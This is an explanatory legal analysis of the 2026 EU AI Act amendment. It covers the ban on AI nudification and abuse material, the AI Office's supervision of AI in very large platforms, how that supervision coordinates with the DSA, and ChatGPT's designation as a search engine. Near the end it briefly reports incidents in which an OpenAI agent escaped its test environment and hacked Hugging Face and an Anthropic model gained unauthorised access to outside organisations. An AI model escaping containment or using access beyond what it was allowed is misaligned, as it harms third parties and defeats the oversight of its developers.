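In January 2026 the AI Act had no specific rule against tools like this, and Article 50 did not yet apply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the 2026 amendment had no such rule either. Parliament and the member states added one after the scandal. The amendment's recitals refer to the "widespread use" of AI systems that generate such material, but do not name Grok.

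The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and has two parts. Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows it, for example for criminal investigations or for testing a system's safeguards.

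A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce this material. It also does so if three conditions are met:

- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or functions
- users can obtain it without significant technical changes to the system
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse

The second route matters for general image tools such as Grok. After January 2026 their providers can hardly call this kind of misuse unforeseeable, so a dispute would probably be about their safeguards. Recital 12 of the amendment gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and output, and detecting abuse. A provider's measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse, but they need not prevent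 all of it.

For adults, the ban leaves out partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, and some of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear. It also applies only to systems that providers offer or deployers use from December 2026, so it does not cover what happened in January. Article 5(1a) prohibits use only by a "deployer", a term that excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, and not, as Stanciuc writes, by anyone who uses an app to make such images. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may therefore fall outside the AI Act, though not outside criminal law. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027.

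National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 6% under the DSA. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok inside X, because the DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risk. But the new ban applies to sites of any size, while the DSA's risk duties do not cover a small "nudification" website that may exist only to undress people in photos.

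The ban's effectiveness may in turn depend on the DSA, since many people find these tools through app stores and search engines. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission asked how they had assessed the risk of gender-based violence and what they were doing to keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

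## Who supervises AI inside the largest platforms since the 2026 amendment

The original AI Act made national market surveillance authorities responsible for most AI systems. The Commission could therefore supervise a chatbot inside a social network under the DSA while authorities in several countries supervised it under the AI Act. Article 75 let the AI Office supervise systems that a company had built on its own general-purpose model, but it did not expressly exclude the national authorities. The 2026 amendment excludes them and extends the AI Office's supervision to AI in very large services.

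Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office is "exclusively competent" for two kinds of AI system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same group
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large service

Other authorities still supervise some systems built on a company's own model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that helps run critical infrastructure or courts, and certain systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Article 75 lists no such exceptions for AI inside a very large service.

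The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. National authorities still supervise all other deployers.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send the office a reasoned request to investigate. The office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. It must also notify the national authority before it restricts or bans a system in that country.

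### Powers and fines

Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office much the same powers over AI systems that the Commission has over very large services under the DSA. The office can request information, order access to an AI system, enter business premises, copy records and question staff. A company may ignore a "simple request" for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. A request by formal decision is binding. If national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.

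Before the AI Office finds a breach, it must send the company preliminary findings. It can also end a case by making the company's own commitments binding. The maximum penalties differ between the laws:

| | AI Act, for systems under the AI Office | DSA, for very large services |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the main duties | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
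| Prohibited AI practice | 7% or €35 million | No separate maximum |
| Incorrect or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million | 1% |
| Penalty for each day of continued non-compliance | 5% of average daily turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |

For large companies, the higher of the two AI Act amounts applies. A platform that offered a prohibited "nudification" tool and also failed to address the risk as the DSA requires could in theory face fines totalling 13% of turnover, although both laws require proportionate penalties. By the end of August 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million under the DSA, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

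### Why legislators centralised supervision

The amendment's recitals give three main reasons for the change. The Commission already enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so it makes sense for it to supervise the systems built on them too. It also supervises very large services under the DSA, and having both roles would let it apply the two laws more coherently. Finally, these services reach so many people that they can cause "complex and large societal harms". The recitals also mention delays in setting up national authorities, but as a reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI.

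Some member states had reservations about how the draft defined the AI Office's new powers. It would have let the Commission specify them further in implementing acts, which the Commission adopts without a new vote in Parliament. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Estonia objected that investigative powers, judicial authorisation and penalties are essential matters that legislators must settle themselves. The final law largely settles them and leaves only procedural matters, such as limitation periods and access to case files, to implementing acts.

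Ireland forwarded a question from ComReg, its telecoms regulator, about who would supervise an AI system that runs on the company's own model but is part of a regulated product. ComReg understood that the authority regulating the product would be responsible, and suggested clearer wording. The final Article 75 lists the exceptions.

The EU's data protection authorities gave a joint opinion on the amendment on 20 January 2026. In the final text, the European Data Protection Supervisor still oversees AI used by EU institutions, and national data protection authorities keep their own powers to question companies. But to get documents that a company drew up for the AI Act, the national authorities must now ask the market surveillance authority. For a chatbot inside a very large service, that authority would probably be the AI Office.

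A broader objection is that the Commission is both a political body and the sole enforcer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), an essay in favour of designating ChatGPT, calls this dual role a "structural vulnerability". The United States has threatened trade measures over the DSA and imposed visa bans on people involved in EU technology regulation. The essay is about the DSA, but the objection became stronger when the amendment also gave the Commission more of the AI Act's enforcement. The counterargument is that national authorities might have less expertise and be even more exposed to pressure from a large company or a foreign government.

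### How Recital 32 connects the two laws

Recital 32 of the amendment describes how the authorities should work together when both laws apply to the same system. Like any recital, it is not binding by itself. The draft sent to member states for comment in February 2026 had nearly the same wording, and none of the 21 states that replied proposed changing it.

The recital makes a service's DSA risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing its AI. Officials should therefore begin with what a platform has already written about its chatbot for the DSA. Unlike the presumption in Recital 118, this starting point does not imply that the company has met its duties under the AI Act.

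The AI Office may still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards ("ex post"), even if the DSA audit found no problem. The articles do not require the office to wait for the yearly DSA assessment. Under Article 75a, it can use its powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation.

When the Commission's DSA staff analyse a platform's documents, they "may seek the opinion of the AI Office" on the results of any risk assessment under the AI Act and on whether one of the Act's prohibitions applies. They do not have to ask, and the recital does not make the Office's opinion binding.

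The authorities should also exchange views regularly and coordinate their cases to respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence. In its 2022 *bpost* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that two proceedings over the same facts can each end in a fine if the laws have different aims, clear rules make the duplication and coordination predictable, the authorities work closely together and the total penalty is proportionate. A company fined under both laws could argue that a recital is too weak a basis for such coordination.

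The duty to consider earlier fines has a firmer basis in the AI Act than in the DSA. Article 99(7) requires the authority that sets a fine to consider fines under other laws for the same conduct, and Article 75c applies this rule to the AI Office. The DSA's article on fines has no equivalent rule. If the DSA fine comes second, the Commission has to rely on the recital and the general principle of proportionality.

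The last clause lets authorities use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". Article 75a(8) is stricter because it limits the use of information that the AI Office collects under that article to the purposes of the AI Act, and does not mention consent. Article 79 of the DSA has a similar rule for information from the Commission's requests, interviews and inspections. That rule does not cover the risk assessments and audits that companies must submit and later publish in part, and the AI Office can at least read the published versions.

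These limits weaken the case for having one institution enforce both laws. If DSA investigators find internal emails showing that a company knew its image generator made illegal pictures, they cannot simply give the emails to the AI Office as evidence; the office would have to ask the company for them itself. In a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks, however, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use the Commission's information as evidence but could consider it when deciding whether to open their own case. A court might apply the same reasoning to the AI Office.

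Neither Recital 32 nor Article 75 mentions the Digital Services Board. The "authorities competent" for the DSA include the national coordinators who make up the Board, but the Board itself has no formal role in an AI Act case. It can still comment on the Commission's DSA findings about a chatbot and discuss AI in its yearly risk report.

### The designation of ChatGPT

The AI Act's legislators anticipated AI search engines in 2024. Recital 119 explains that an AI system can be an intermediary service under the DSA, for example when a chatbot searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer.

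On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine, alongside Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That is more than three times the threshold for designation and well above Bing's 119 million.

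The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that searches "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's essay argues that "in any format" covers a written answer as well as a list of links. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer prompts by searching the web.

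The Commission could also have treated ChatGPT as a platform. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper by researchers at the think tank The Future Society, argues that ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a platform, because it offers custom applications and persistent conversations. But platforms have limited liability for what their users post. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out that calling ChatGPT a platform might have helped OpenAI argue that the chatbot's answers are other people's content.

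It is still unclear whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that a question about who is standing in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, said that risks such as emotional dependency fall outside the law's strictest duties.

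Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the designation more broadly. They note that it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that Article 34 of the DSA covers a service and its "related systems". The chat function could be one of these systems. The Commission's announcement partly supports this reading, since the Commission claims powers to investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system".

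The narrower reading also has support, because OpenAI's figure counts only search users and the Commission has designated parts of services before. It based WhatsApp's January 2026 designation on the Channels feature, and Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention that Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messaging. But ChatGPT's search and chat share one interface and often one conversation, so they are harder to separate than public posts and private messages. The broader reading is more convincing for risks that come from this shared design, but less certain for a companion-like conversation that never involves a search.

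The dispute hardly affects supervision under the AI Act. OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office supervises the whole system either way. But the AI Act does not fully replace the DSA's risk duties. It prohibits manipulative AI only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and it imposes no general duty to assess how a chatbot affects users' mental well-being.

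The DSA's additional duties apply four months after the company receives notice of the designation. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land gives the end of December. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) wrongly gives the end of November, only three months after the decision.

### Four cases

The following cases show who would supervise AI on and around large platforms. "Commission" means the Commission's DSA staff, and "national authority" means a market surveillance authority.

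| Case | DSA | AI Act | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's search function | Commission, with Ireland's coordinator for the general duties | AI Office, for both system and model | Overlap; possible DSA gap for chat without search |
| Another firm's assistant inside a very large marketplace | Commission, for the marketplace | AI Office for the assistant's provider; national authority for the marketplace as deployer | Overlap, with the AI Act's supervision split |
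| Chatbot with fewer than 45 million EU users | National coordinator, if the chatbot counts as an intermediary service | AI Office if it runs on the company's own model; otherwise usually a national authority | Gap: no DSA duty to assess systemic risks |
| Publisher that posts a deepfake on a very large platform | Commission, for the platform | National authority, for the publisher as deployer | Possible gap between the publisher's case and the platform's |

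Suppose a start-up develops a shopping assistant and offers it under its own name within a very large marketplace. The AI Office supervises the start-up because its product is built into a very large service, while a national authority supervises the much larger marketplace's use of the assistant. If the marketplace instead commissions the assistant and offers it under its own brand, the marketplace becomes the provider and the AI Office supervises it. The difference has limited practical effect because deployers of an ordinary chatbot have few duties under the AI Act, and the Commission can still examine the marketplace's risk assessment under the DSA.

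For smaller chatbots, the supervising authority under the AI Act depends on who made the model, not on how many people use them. A chatbot with 100,000 users comes under the AI Office if it runs on its provider's own general-purpose model, while one with 40 million users that runs on another company's model usually comes under a national authority. The DSA may not apply to either chatbot if it doesn't search the web or host users' content.

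In the deepfake case, the national authority can ask why the publisher did not label the video, and the Commission can ask how the platform deals with such videos in general. If the national authority finds evidence that the platform removed the label, the Commission could use it under Recital 32 only if "the undertaking" agrees, but the recital does not specify whether this means the publisher or the platform.

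### Staff, procedure and first actions

The AI Office has taken on this work with a little over 125 staff, who also handle general-purpose models and other tasks. The Commission has designated 28 very large services, many of which contain several AI systems. The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office but makes them subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any new posts. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, whereas the DSA lets the Commission charge very large services a yearly fee even if they have done nothing wrong.

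National authorities still supervise independent deployers and most systems that run on another company's model. Coordination is easier where one body applies both the DSA and the AI Act. A 2025 German government draft gave the main role under the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur, which was already the DSA coordinator. Italy's 2025 AI law instead put the national cybersecurity agency in charge of market surveillance, while the communications regulator AGCOM coordinates the DSA.

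On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation on procedure in AI Office cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year. The AI Office does not need the regulation to be in force to open a case, but the regulation would settle disputes about access to files and deadlines in advance.

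The AI Office's first known actions concern AI models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

In October the Commission confirmed that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers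 disagree about whether the AI Act applies, partly because it generally excludes testing before a product reaches the market.

These incidents concern security and loss of control, not the risks of a search engine, so they do not show how the AI Office works with the DSA staff. That could become clear from January 2027, when OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's risks under the DSA while the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and its models.

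The closest test so far came on 2 December 2026, when the Commission sent DSA requests about nudification tools to app stores, Google Search and Meta. The AI Office would need these companies' consent to use their answers as evidence against the tools' makers, because of the limits on sharing information.
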